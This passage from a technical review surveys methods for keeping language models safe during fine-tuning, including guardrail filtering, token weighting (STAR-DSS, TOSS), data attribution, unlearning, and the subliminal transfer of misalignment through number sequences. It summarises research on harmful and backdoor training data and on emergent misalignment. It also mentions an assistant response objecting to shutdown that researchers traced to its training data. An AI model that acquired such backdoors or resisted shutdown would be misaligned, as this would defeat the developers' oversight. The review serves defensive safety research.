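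Llama 2 answered 4.6% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the same harmful examples with this loss, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the first tokens can also matter to the customer's task. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama 2 solved 37.4% of the test problems with the constraint and 41.7% without it, while Gemma did equally well either way.

The loss in performance can be much larger. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on mathematics problems mixed with 10% harmful examples. Ordinary training raised its accuracy from 57% to 82%, but training with the constraint on early tokens left it at 56%. They proposed protecting particular tokens instead of positions. They compared a safety-trained model with a counterpart that had no safety training, and chose the 50 tokens whose probability in responses to harmful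 questions had risen most. The top ten include "cannot", but also "I", "or", "but" and the full stop. Their method keeps the new model's probabilities for these 50 tokens close to the original's throughout the response. With this method, the Qwen model reached 81% accuracy and answered 29.5% of the requests in one harmful test set, compared with 94.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 7% before any. Much of a model's safety can evidently depend on structural tokens, which a rule like FineHarm's would never mark.

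### Keeping or dropping whole examples

These constraints apply to every example, harmful or not. The more common approach is to filter out harmful examples. A provider can run a guardrail model over the customer's data and train only on the examples that pass.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (Peng et al., 2025) tested guardrail models as filters for fine-tuning data, using a small Llama model and a dataset in which every example was harmful. Its safety score is the share of responses to harmful requests that GPT-4o judged safe. On the AdvBench requests, the original model scored 90.19%, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 3.27%. Filtering with Granite Guardian, which missed 3% of the harmful examples, gave a score of 79.23%. Filtering with Llama Guard 3, which missed 18%, gave 56.35%. A perfect filter would have removed every example and left the model unchanged,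 so the examples that each guardrail missed account for the whole drop from 90.19%.

Guardrails make more mistakes when a response mixes safe and unsafe parts. On one set of mixed responses, Granite Guardian's miss rate rose to 34%, and the safety score after filtering fell to 14.81%. Even without these mistakes, any single decision about a whole mixed response would be wrong for part of it, as it would be for a web page that is only partly medical.

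Other filters rank examples instead of using a guardrail to classify them. SEAL (2024) uses a trusted set of safe examples to learn which of the customer's examples to keep. When Peng and colleagues used it to keep the top-ranked 80% of a dataset that was 10% harmful, the safety score was only 15.77%. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranks examples by how closely a model's internal states on them resemble its states on a reference set, so its results depend on that set. The paper says that filtering data can't fully prevent the loss of safety, and suggests combining it with a safer training method.

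The same filter may help one model more than another. Zhang and colleagues tested several filters by dropping the riskiest fifth of two harmless instruction datasets. Without filtering, one of the datasets severely weakened a Qwen model's safety but had no obvious effect on Llama 3. Whether a customer's data is safe therefore depends on which model is trained on it.

### Weighting each chunk by a guardrail's judgement

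Peng and colleagues' own method, STAR-DSS, keeps every example but changes what the model learns from each part of it. It uses the same guardrails, but has them judge a response repeatedly as it gets longer. The guardrail reads the prompt and the first five tokens of the response, then the prompt and the first ten, and so on. Each time, the researchers take the guardrail's raw scores for the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe", $s$ and $u$, and turn them into a number between 0 and 1:

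$$v = \frac{e^s}{e^s + e^u}$$

They call this the STAR score. A value near 1 means the guardrail classifies the response so far as safe. In a response written to switch between safe and unsafe text, the score fell over the unsafe part and rose again over the safe parts. It stayed near 1 throughout ordinary mathematics answers and near 0 throughout the harmful dataset.

All five tokens in a chunk get the score that the guardrail gave at the end of that chunk. The score then divides the training signal between two aims, learning the customer's text and staying close to the original model:

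$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, v_i\,\ell_i + (1 - v_i)\,\lambda D_i \,\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss $\ell_i$ on token $i$, weighted by the score $v_i$. In the second term, $D_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the original model's. The constant $\lambda$, which Peng and colleagues set to 0.5, scales the second term. If a chunk scores 0.9, the ordinary loss has a weight of 0.9 and the divergence a weight of 0.05. If it scores 0.1, the weights are 0.1 and 0.45.

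This goes further than loss masking, because what the model learns from the rest of the data can still change its predictions at a masked position. The second term pulls those predictions back towards the original model's. That should help most at the start of a response, where the original model is much more likely to refuse than comply. Deep inside a harmful answer, the original model may favour continuing, because safety training hardly changed its predictions there. At those positions, the second term can stop the model from getting worse but probably can't make it safe.

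### What the theorem guarantees

Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let $H$ be the share of a model's responses that are harmful. Then:

$$H_{\text{new}} \le H_{\text{orig}} + \sqrt{2\varepsilon} + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average divergence between the new and original models, summed over a whole response, and $\delta$ is the guardrail's worst-case chance of missing a harmful chunk. In words, fine-tuning can't make a model much more harmful if its responses stay close to the original's and the guardrail rarely misses a harmful chunk.

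The theorem shows less than it seems to. An earlier step in the proof gives the same inequality without $\delta$, and that step holds for any two models, regardless of how they were trained. It follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that two sets of probabilities with a small divergence can't disagree much about any event. The theorem therefore shows that a model that stays close to a safe model is nearly as safe, but not that this loss keeps the model close. Peng and colleagues do derive a limit on $\varepsilon$ from the training loss, but they do so by dividing by the smallest value of $1 - v$ in the data. If any chunk looks almost perfectly safe, that value is near zero and the limit is too high to be useful.

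The bound is also loose. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, it allows the share of harmful responses to rise by 20 percentage points. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an average divergence of only 0.0025 per token in a 200-token response, it allows a rise of 100 points, which rules out nothing. The case for STAR-DSS therefore has to rest on the experiments.

### How well STAR-DSS works

On the entirely harmful dataset, STAR-DSS with Granite Guardian gave a safety score of 89.42%, close to the original model's 90.19% and ten points above filtering with the same guardrail. Scores on two general knowledge tests stayed within half a point of the original model's. Filtering also preserved those scores, and this experiment can't show whether a method spares useful text because the dataset contained none.

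A more realistic test used school mathematics problems as the customer's task. In one version, Peng and colleagues replaced 5% of the problems with harmful examples. In another, they mixed mathematics problems, harmful examples and trusted examples of safe behaviour in a 9:1:1 ratio.

| Method | Safety, no trusted examples | Mathematics | Safety, with trusted examples | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
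| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.23% | 32.98% | 89.50% | 34.95% |
| Dropping flagged examples | 55.19% | 34.65% | 94.23% | 35.56% |
| Constraint on first five tokens | 0.96% | 12.36% | 77.50% | 7.96% |
| STAR-DSS | 95.00% | 36.39% | 97.50% | 35.10% |

Without trusted examples, STAR-DSS was far safer than the alternatives and did not reduce mathematics performance. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by its results in this setting, which slightly favors the method, but halving or doubling $\lambda$ lowered the safety score by only about one point. With trusted examples, even ordinary fine-tuning was fairly safe, and STAR-DSS beat filtering by about three points. A provider that has a good set of safe examples may therefore not need to score tokens.

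The constraint on the first five tokens did much worse here than in Qi and colleagues' own tests. Peng and colleagues suspect that its settings need careful tuning for each model. They also report a constraint strength of 0.2 on the first token, where Qi and colleagues used 0.5, so the comparison may be a little unfair. Even so, with a method that scores the text, researchers don't have to guess in advance which positions matter.

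STAR-DSS was also less sensitive to the choice of guardrail. On the harmful dataset, its safety score with four different guardrails ranged from 85.58% to 90.19%. The highest score came with the version of Llama Guard that missed 18% of the examples, and the lowest with a larger Granite Guardian that missed 3%, which contradicts Peng and colleagues' claim that safety followed the guardrail's miss rate. Graded scores may explain why the choice of guardrail mattered less. If a guardrail narrowly passes a harmful example, filtering keeps all of it, whereas in STAR-DSS a score of 0.6 still reduces the weight on learning it. On mixed responses like those the filter had failed to catch, STAR-DSS still had a safety score of 84.62%.

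Smaller chunks gave only modest improvements. In a test on mixed responses, judging every token gave a safety score of 86.92%, and judging every fifteenth gave 81.54%. For 100 harmful examples on eight graphics processors, judging every token took just under two minutes, more than four times as long as the roughly 26 seconds for judging every fifth.

### Scoring tokens with two reference models

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* introduced TOSS, a method that uses no guardrail. Its developers first looked for the tokens at which fine-tuning damages safety. They fine-tuned a model on a mixture of ordinary and harmful examples, then measured at each token whether the model's predictions had moved away from those of the safe original and towards those of a model with degraded safety.

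The shift was strongest in the first few tokens of the response, where agreement to help replaced refusal. It also appeared in later tokens, including words like "crime" and others that looked harmless.

Masking the first five tokens of every response made the model safer but worse at its task. Some of the customer's examples are multiple-choice questions whose responses start with the letter of the right option, so the mask excludes the answer from training and leaves the less important words after it. The mask also does nothing about the later tokens.

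TOSS chooses tokens individually, using two reference models that start from the same original. The researchers fine-tune one on harmful examples and the other on good examples of the customer's kind of task. Each token's score is its loss under the task model minus its loss under the harmful one:

$$S_i = \ell_i^{\text{task}} - \ell_i^{\text{harm}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{harm}}(y_i \mid c_i)}{p_{\text{task}}(y_i \mid c_i)}$$

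If the harmful model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the task model gives it 0.1, the score is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If both give it 0.9, the score is zero. Subtracting one loss from the other prevents the method from flagging words merely because they are common or rare. Both models predict "the" well in most places and an unusual surname poorly, so neither word should score highly. *Two to Tango* (2026) notes that the harmful model serves here only as a detector and that nobody should try to preserve its behaviour.

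The researchers rank all the response tokens in the dataset by score and mask the top 10%. The high-scoring tokens are unevenly spread, so this masks a large share of the tokens in harmful examples and almost none in many harmless ones. When the researchers instead masked 10% of each response, the model was much less safe.

### How well TOSS works

The main experiment used a dataset of 90,000 general instructions and 22,000 harmful examples. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the whole dataset, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. With Llama 3, TOSS won 87.54% of comparisons on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, and 68.37% on the customer's task. SEAL won 68.83% and 57.41%, respectively.

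TOSS and SEAL differ in both how they score text and the unit they remove, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the unit. A better test is a version of TOSS that averaged the same scores over each example and dropped the worst examples whole. It did substantially worse than masking tokens, which is good evidence that selecting tokens rather than whole examples helps.

The win rates make the models sound safer than they are, because the comparison model was very unsafe. The share of HEx-PHI requests that succeeded fell from 86.96% with ordinary fine-tuning to 54.54% with TOSS. On another set of harmful requests, it fell only from 96.25% to 78.90%. A request counted as successful if the response contained no standard refusal phrase, which probably overstates the danger. One response begins "Oh no, little one!" and declines as if to a small child, without any of the usual wording.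 But a language model that rated the harm in HEx-PHI responses from 1 to 5 gave TOSS an average of 2.72, down from 4.18.

Masking a fixed 10% of tokens may be part of the problem. About a fifth of the examples were harmful, so if their responses were of average length, even a perfect ranking would have left half of their tokens in training. Masking more tokens made the models safer, but beyond some point it made them worse at the task.

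The results also depend on the quality of the harmful reference model. In a test with Llama 2, training the reference model on fewer than half as many harmful examples lowered the win rate on HEx-PHI from about 70% to 44%, which is worse than not masking at all. To fix this, the researchers find the customer's examples with the highest-scoring tokens, add them to the harmful model's training data and score everything again. After two rounds, the win rate was about 74% whichever reference model they started from. For Llama 3, two rounds reduced the success rate on HEx-PHI to 43.63%.

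TOSS had few side effects. The model refused about 1% of ordinary requests, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning, and its general knowledge was almost unchanged. On a test of common misconceptions, it scored 45.78%, close to the original model's 47.12%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced the score to 15.91%. Some of the apparent gain in usefulness may therefore come from masking text that was false as well as harmful.

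### What the two scores measure

These experiments don't compare STAR-DSS and TOSS directly, and the two methods' results come from different models, data and measures of safety. The STAR score is a judge's view of the whole response so far, while the TOSS score measures whether the next token is more typical of harmful responses than of the customer's task.

Suppose a response recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and then adds "Store the bottle in a cool, dry place." A guardrail that scores the whole response so far may still rate it unsafe, so STAR-DSS would give the harmless sentence little weight in training. Both of TOSS's reference models would assign high probability to "dry place" after "cool", so those words would score near zero and stay in training. TOSS is better suited to keeping structural tokens in training, but it could miss ordinary words that are dangerous only in combination,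 such as a number in the dose, which might be no more typical of harmful text than of any other.

The scores also depend on different resources. STAR-DSS needs a guardrail, and its scores depend on what that guardrail classifies as unsafe. TOSS needs examples of harm and of the task, and its scores reflect any differences between them. Those include differences of style, so a customer whose legitimate data is blunt or informal could lose harmless tokens if the harmful examples are written the same way. TOSS does generalise to some extent. Its results on HEx-PHI were about as good when privacy violations were left out of the harmful model's training data and added to the customer's.

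Neither score measures what training on a token does to the model, so both can fail on text that looks harmless but weakens safety. If a guardrail rates every chunk as safe, the STAR-DSS loss becomes the ordinary fine-tuning loss and offers no protection. The TOSS paper tests its method on a dataset that has no explicitly harmful examples but includes some that earlier work found to weaken safety. On HEx-PHI, TOSS's win rate over ordinary fine-tuning was only 55.75%, almost the same as SEAL's 55.57%.

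## Tracing a model's behaviour back to training tokens

Retraining a model without a particular text and comparing the results directly measures that text's effect, but doing this for every example, let alone every token, would take too much compute. Training data attribution methods instead estimate this effect from the finished model. A developer picks a behaviour, such as a harmful response, and the method scores each training example or token by how much it contributed.

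### Influence functions

Most of these methods descend from influence functions, a technique from statistics. Suppose a developer raised the weight on one training token from 1 to 1.01 and trained the model again. The parameters would settle in a slightly different place, and the behaviour would change slightly. An influence function estimates the size of that change without any retraining:

$$I_i = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

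Here $f$ measures the behaviour, usually as the log-probability the model gives a particular response. The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast $f$ changes with each parameter, and $\nabla \ell_i$ does the same for the loss on training token $i$. The Hessian, $H$, describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained parameters. Where the curvature is high, one token can hardly move the parameters because the rest of the training data holds them in place. The influence of a whole example is the sum of the influences of its tokens.

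If a model has a single parameter, the curvature is 4, and the behaviour $f$ changes at a rate of 3 and the token's loss at a rate of −2, the influence is $-3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-2) = 1.5$. Adding 0.01 to the token's weight would therefore raise $f$ by about 0.015.

In a real model, $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It also introduced token-level estimates for models of this size.

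They defined a token's influence in several ways. The formula above treats the token as a prediction target, so it estimates the effect of loss masking. They also estimated the effect of erasing a token from the model's input, which is closer to token removal, but they weren't satisfied with their formulation. Most of their illustrations use a simpler method, which splits influence by the position at which the model processes the text. This split is easy to misread because the share at each position also reflects the tokens before and after it, and because the highlighting falls one token early. If a passage matters because the model learns to predict "George" in "President George Washington", the word "President" is highlighted.

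The choice of definition can change which token scores highest, and therefore which one a developer would remove. When the model completed "Water is composed of" with "hydrogen and oxygen", the most influential passage was about hydrogen cars. Within that passage, the simple split gave a high score to "of", erasing prediction targets gave one to "hydrogen", and erasing inputs gave one to "water". Grosse and colleagues recommend the simple split only for finding roughly which sentence or paragraph mattered, and they learned little from whether a token's score was positive or negative.

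The scores for prediction targets take fairly little compute. Grosse and colleagues nudged the model's parameters towards the response they were tracing and checked which training tokens became more probable. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a similar score, based on the difference in a token's probability between two updated copies of the model. This score picked out a complete descriptive phrase, "centered on the city of Rome", in a factual passage, and first-person narration in a test of style.

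Training text can influence a behaviour without resembling it. Grosse and colleagues traced a response in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages they found only shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing". In a model with 52 billion parameters, they included a science-fiction scene with a lonely computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert. A filter for text about misbehaving AI might catch the first but would probably miss the second. The researchers could search only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they may have missed more influential passages. They also found that influence was spread over many texts, so deleting a few may not remove a behaviour.

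### A Bayesian version

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They keep training the finished model while adding random noise, so that its parameters wander among nearby settings. At each stop they record the loss on every token. The influence of training token $i$ on another token $j$ is then:

$$I_{ij} = -\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$$

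The covariance is positive when the two losses tend to rise and fall together. In that case, giving token $i$ more weight would also lower the loss on token $j$, which is why the formula has a minus sign. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the losses on "She" and the French "elle" moved together, as did those on "3" and "three".

Both definitions concern the same small change of weight, and they give nearly the same answer in simple models, where the classical formula is valid. In practice, they differ mainly in how much detail they provide. Grosse and colleagues score training tokens against a whole response, while Kreer and colleagues get a score for every pair of tokens from one set of recorded losses. Kreer and colleagues' method has to run the model over all the texts at every stop, so it suits a small number of texts better than a whole corpus. It predicted the results of retraining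 about as well as the best classical methods. However, the wandering may not sample the nearby settings fairly, and the scores depend on choices that have little theory behind them, such as how far the parameters may wander.

### Why ordinary words drown the signal

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, found that using a whole unsafe response as the behaviour $f$ works poorly when the response is long. Most of its tokens are ordinary language, and attributing them leads back to ordinary training examples. The unsafe tokens have larger gradients, but there are too few of them to outweigh the rest. As a rough illustration, suppose that 10 tokens in a 200-token response are unsafe and that each has five times the gradient of an ordinary token. The other 190 tokens would still supply 190/240 of the total gradient, or nearly four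 fifths.

Pan and colleagues' correction is to trace known unsafe training examples instead of the model's response. A guardrail model screens the training data and flags fewer than 200 candidates, and people discard the harmless ones. The method then ranks all the training examples by how closely the direction of their gradients matches that of the combined gradient of the confirmed unsafe examples. For short responses, such as those in a test of gender bias, the researchers found this correction unnecessary and traced the responses directly.

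In one test, the researchers hid 97 unsafe examples among about 41,700 harmless ones, 127 of which paired a harmful request with a safe answer. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. On this measure, their method beat the best existing detectors by up to 7.5% for harmful responses and up to 44.1% for gender bias. Models retrained on the filtered data were also safer.

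The confirmed examples also contain ordinary words, so the correction doesn't remove the source of the problem. It probably helps because the examples share their harmfulness but not their ordinary wording, so combining their gradients makes the harmfulness stand out. The correction also makes attribution somewhat less appealing, because attribution is supposed to work for harms that nobody has defined in advance. If the guardrail doesn't recognise a kind of harm, Pan and colleagues have no confirmed examples to start from.

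The same dilution happens inside training documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. Since the facts existed nowhere else, the researchers knew which documents the model had learned them from. In one of their harder settings, the model learned each fact from 50 documents, and an equal number of irrelevant documents were worded like the test questions. A standard method that compares gradients found 1% of the right documents. It found 30% when the researchers scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of by the average of all its tokens.

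The loss caused part of the remaining problem. The gradient of the ordinary loss on a token includes a factor of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. If the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the crucial word with probability 0.99, the factor is 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a word predicted with probability 0.5. The words the model has learned best therefore contribute almost nothing to the calculation. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss whose gradient lacks this factor. This change alone raised the share of documents found to 35%, and combining it with the ten-token rule raised the share to 100%.

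These gains are large, but the task was artificial, and a plain keyword search also did well because the invented names were distinctive. In a second test, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents from an existing dataset of facts, retrained the model and measured how much factual accuracy it lost. With both changes, the drop for EK-FAC grew from 30% to 46%. Most of the benefit came from the new loss, and choosing the top tokens made little difference. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports a similar dilution in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own graded answers. In all three training runs, the gradient of a single trigger token pointed towards the behaviour, but the gradient of the whole answer didn't reveal it.

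### Scoring training tokens from one backward pass

Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT) scores tokens using less compute. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that gradients over billions of parameters are noisy and hard to store. They instead use the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's internal state at one layer, which describes how that state would have to change to make a response more likely. A single backward pass, the calculation that works out gradients during training, gives this gradient for every token in an example.

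RepT begins by ranking whole examples. It describes each one by two lists of numbers, the internal state at the last token of the prompt and the gradient at the first token of the response. Training examples whose lists resemble those of the bad response rank highest. Within a high-ranking example, the score of token $i$ is:

$$s_i = g_i \cdot (q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_m)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient at the training token, and $q_1$ to $q_m$ are the gradients at the $m$ tokens of the bad response, all scaled to the same length. A training token scores highly if it changes the internal state in the same direction as the bad response does. The scaling keeps a well-learned token from scoring near zero just because its gradient is small. But it also gives every ordinary word in the bad response as much weight as the harmful ones, so the dilution that Pan and colleagues describe could affect these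 scores too.

Li and colleagues tested RepT by planting bad examples in a set of harmless instructions and fine-tuning three models on the mixture. Some of the planted examples were harmful answers, and others were backdoors, which teach a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In the harmful-answer test with Llama 2, 99.6% of RepT's top 100 examples were planted, compared with 42.5% for the best of six other methods. In the backdoor test, the figures were 99.9% and 8.5%. Results for the other two models were similar.

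These figures are for ranking whole examples, which uses only one token from each response, so they aren't evidence that the token scores are accurate. The test was also fairly easy. The planted examples differed sharply from the other examples, and harmful answers tend to stand out most in their first few tokens, where RepT takes its gradient.

### How reliable the estimates are

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares attribution methods on practical tasks. One task requires a method to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. In a harder version, the harmless data includes harmful requests that receive a refusal, as real safety training data does. Attribution methods did substantially worse on this version. They evidently rely partly on an example's subject or style, which a refusal shares with the harmful answer it replaces.

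No method did best on every task, and simpler tools that don't measure influence, such as guardrail classifiers, sometimes matched or beat the attribution methods. Jiao and colleagues therefore question when a developer needs attribution. For finding openly harmful examples, the benchmark gives little reason to prefer attribution to a classifier.

A good ranking on planted data also doesn't prove that the method has measured influence, since planted examples are usually recognisable by other means. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter test in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property of English, such as the agreement in "The boy hurt himself", and removed every sentence with that property from a training corpus. They trained one GPT-2-style model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one. If only the full model preferred the correct sentence to "The boy hurt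 herself", it must have learned this from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence methods ranked those sentences highly. They ran similar tests with facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland.

The highly ranked sentences were relevant on average, but many didn't contain the property itself and were related to it in some other way. The number that contained it, and how the others were related, varied with the property, the size of the model and the method. These rankings are good enough for generating hypotheses about where a behaviour came from, but they are a weak basis for deleting text, because the top-ranked sentences include both the cause and sentences that resemble it.

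The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does in large models, and retraining the same model with a different random seed can change the quantity being estimated. Scoring examples one at a time can also miss what a group of them teaches together. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus, and models still learned to accept such phrases, apparently from related ones. Since methods can disagree, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the conclusion they prefer.

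### Filtering habits out of fine-tuning data

The practical test of attribution is to remove the examples it identifies and see whether the model changes. In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried this on OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They took a version not yet fine-tuned as an assistant, trained it on 25,000 documents from the official fine-tuning data, and chose seven behaviours that were more common after training. These included using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests.

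For each behaviour, the researchers scored every document with a language-model judge, with a linear probe and related methods that use the model's internal states, and with EK-FAC, which estimates influence. They removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% of the documents, retrained the model from the same starting point and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. For most behaviours, targeted removal did no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model any less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid.

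They also deleted every pair of asterisks, which mark bold text, from the training documents, but the share of answers containing bold text didn't fall. A program can find the asterisks without error, so this amounts to token filtering with nearly perfect labels, and better detection of the offending tokens wouldn't have helped.

Refusal was the exception, because removing the documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest did reduce it. When Rosser and Lee trained a model only on coding problems, the other behaviours appeared, some more weakly, but refusal didn't increase. Adding the top-ranked refusal documents to the coding problems brought the increase back.

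A basic check of the methods used training data in which the source of the bad behaviour was known: 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on narrow bad advice like this can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Each method then removed the 6,000 examples it scored highest.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Risky examples removed, out of 6,000 | Misaligned answers after retraining |
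|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Internal states | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge had an advantage because risky financial advice is easy to recognise by reading. EK-FAC did little better than chance at reducing misalignment, even though it is the only method in the table designed to estimate the effect of training on an example. The method based on internal states removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but reduced misalignment much more. Some risky examples must therefore contribute more to misalignment than others, or some harmless examples must have helped keep the model aligned. Either way, precision and recall against the source labels don't fully predict how much a filter reduces misalignment.

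Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the failure with ordinary habits. The fine-tuning data may teach these habits through faint signals spread over nearly every document, so no small part of it is responsible. Or the model may have learned them earlier as parts of an assistant character, and almost any fine-tuning on assistant-style answers brings out the whole character. They favour the second explanation. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 had trained on a large amount of mathematics, code and instruction-following text, including Tulu 3, which is also a source of the fine-tuning data. Just starting the untuned model's reasoning with "Okay," moved it closer to the fine-tuned model on most of the behaviours, though not on refusal.

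They also repeated the filtering on an earlier version of the model that had not seen the instruction-following text. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, which fits their explanation. But it still worked less well than they expected, so exposure to that text doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

The study has clear limits. To save computing time, Rosser and Lee used about 1% of the official fine-tuning data and trained only a small set of added parameters. Their model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. They measured each behaviour on 100 questions, so they could have missed small effects. They also chose the behaviours by hand, and their findings might not apply to a behaviour that depends on a few documents, as refusal seems to.

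### Traits that pass through number sequences

In the OLMo experiment, the habit was visible in the training text, but removing it from the text had no effect. A model can also pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it, which is called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with a teacher instructed to be malicious. After training on its number sequences, a Qwen student gave misaligned answers to about 30% of open-ended questions, up from zero.

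Suppose several teachers, each with a different favourite animal, continue one of these sequences. At most positions they would choose the same next token. The tokens at positions where their choices differ are called divergence tokens. According to Liu and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found that these tokens carry the trait. When they restricted the loss to divergence tokens, the trait still passed to the student, and when they masked the loss on those tokens, it passed less strongly.

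Liu and colleagues looked for the reason by measuring how much each token reflects the teacher's instructions. For token $i$, their preference gap is:

$$G_i = \log p(y_i \mid \text{trait prompt}, c_i) - \text{average of } \log p(y_i \mid \text{neutral prompt}, c_i)$$

The average is over several neutral prompts. The gap is similar in form to the TOSS score, but it compares two kinds of prompt instead of two reference models. A number equally probable under all the prompts therefore has a gap of zero.

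The five tokens with the largest absolute gaps in each sequence accounted for an average of 71% of the total absolute gap for the malicious teacher and 67% for the owl-loving one. The sequences were about 40 tokens long, so five tokens would have accounted for about 13% if the gap had been spread evenly.

This may explain why masking a few tokens weakens the effect, but the gap measures how the teacher's instructions shape the text, not how the text affects the student. For single examples, the gap correlated only weakly with the effect of one training step on the student (0.05 to 0.27). The relationship was much clearer over many steps and examples. When Liu and colleagues sorted the malicious teacher's sequences into six groups by average gap, Qwen students trained on the two highest groups gave misaligned answers 36% and 41% of the time, while a student trained on the lowest group never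 did. Llama showed hardly any pattern, because little of the trait had passed to the student in the first place.

The result also depends on which model is trained on the numbers. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained each student on the sequences with the largest gaps by that student's own measure. The Qwen student gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time, compared with 0.43% for the Llama student and 0.21% for the Gemma student.

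A search for visibly hazardous spans would find nothing in such data, because to a reader every token is just a number. A guardrail or a knowledge-based token filter would have no reason to flag any of them. In the training sense, however, a few tokens in each sequence carry most of the hazard, so the idea of a hazardous token still has some use, although the same number could be harmless in another sequence, for another trait or for another model. A developer can find these tokens only by comparing their probabilities under different instructions, which requires already suspecting the trait. So far the experiments have transferred preferences and a tendency to misbehave. They don't show that a model can learn detailed facts this way, so they give less reason to doubt filters aimed at dangerous knowledge.

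If nobody can pick out the tokens, a developer can limit the change in the model instead. Liu and colleagues used a fixed set of questions and answers to regularly measure how far the student had drifted towards the trait, and added a penalty to the loss whenever it drifted too far. In the Qwen experiment with the malicious teacher, this cut misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% without reducing accuracy on the number task. A general penalty on departing from the original model, like the second term in STAR-DSS, did as well only when it lowered accuracy by about 12 points. But the targeted penalty works only for a trait the developer has named in advance, and Liu and colleagues leave open how to handle a large or unknown set of traits.

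## Weighting tokens in unlearning

Developers who want a finished model to lose particular knowledge can at least say what that knowledge is, and they usually have texts that contain it. They still have to decide which words in those texts to suppress. Unlearning trains on a forget set and a retain set together. With a separate weight for each forget token, the loss is:

$$L(\theta, z) = R(\theta) + z_1f_1(\theta) + z_2f_2(\theta) + \dots + z_nf_n(\theta)$$

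Here $R(\theta)$ is the ordinary loss on the whole retain set, $f_i(\theta)$ is the forget loss on token $i$ of the forget set, and $z_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1. In basic unlearning, every weight is 1 and $f_i$ is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. This equals $\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives the token.

Reversing the loss on every token damages ordinary language because it suppresses structural tokens along with the forget-specific ones. The reversed loss also has no lower limit. Reducing a probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by 4.6, as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.01, so training keeps lowering the probability of words that the model has already stopped producing.

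In *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from unlearning on MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC news articles. The original model scored 0.55 on questions about the articles it was supposed to keep. Training with the reversed loss on the forget articles alone reduced that score to zero. Adding the retain loss raised it only to 0.17, so a retain set by itself gives limited protection.

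### Two benchmarks about people

Most research on choosing tokens uses TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning. It consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. Researchers can therefore train a second model on only the remaining authors and use it as an example of perfect forgetting.

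RWKU is more realistic because it covers real public figures, whom a model already knows about from pretraining. The forget texts are paragraphs about each person, but the test uses separate questions, so the model has to forget the facts and not just the wording of the paragraphs. Other questions cover neighbouring facts that the model should keep.

### Four ways to choose tokens

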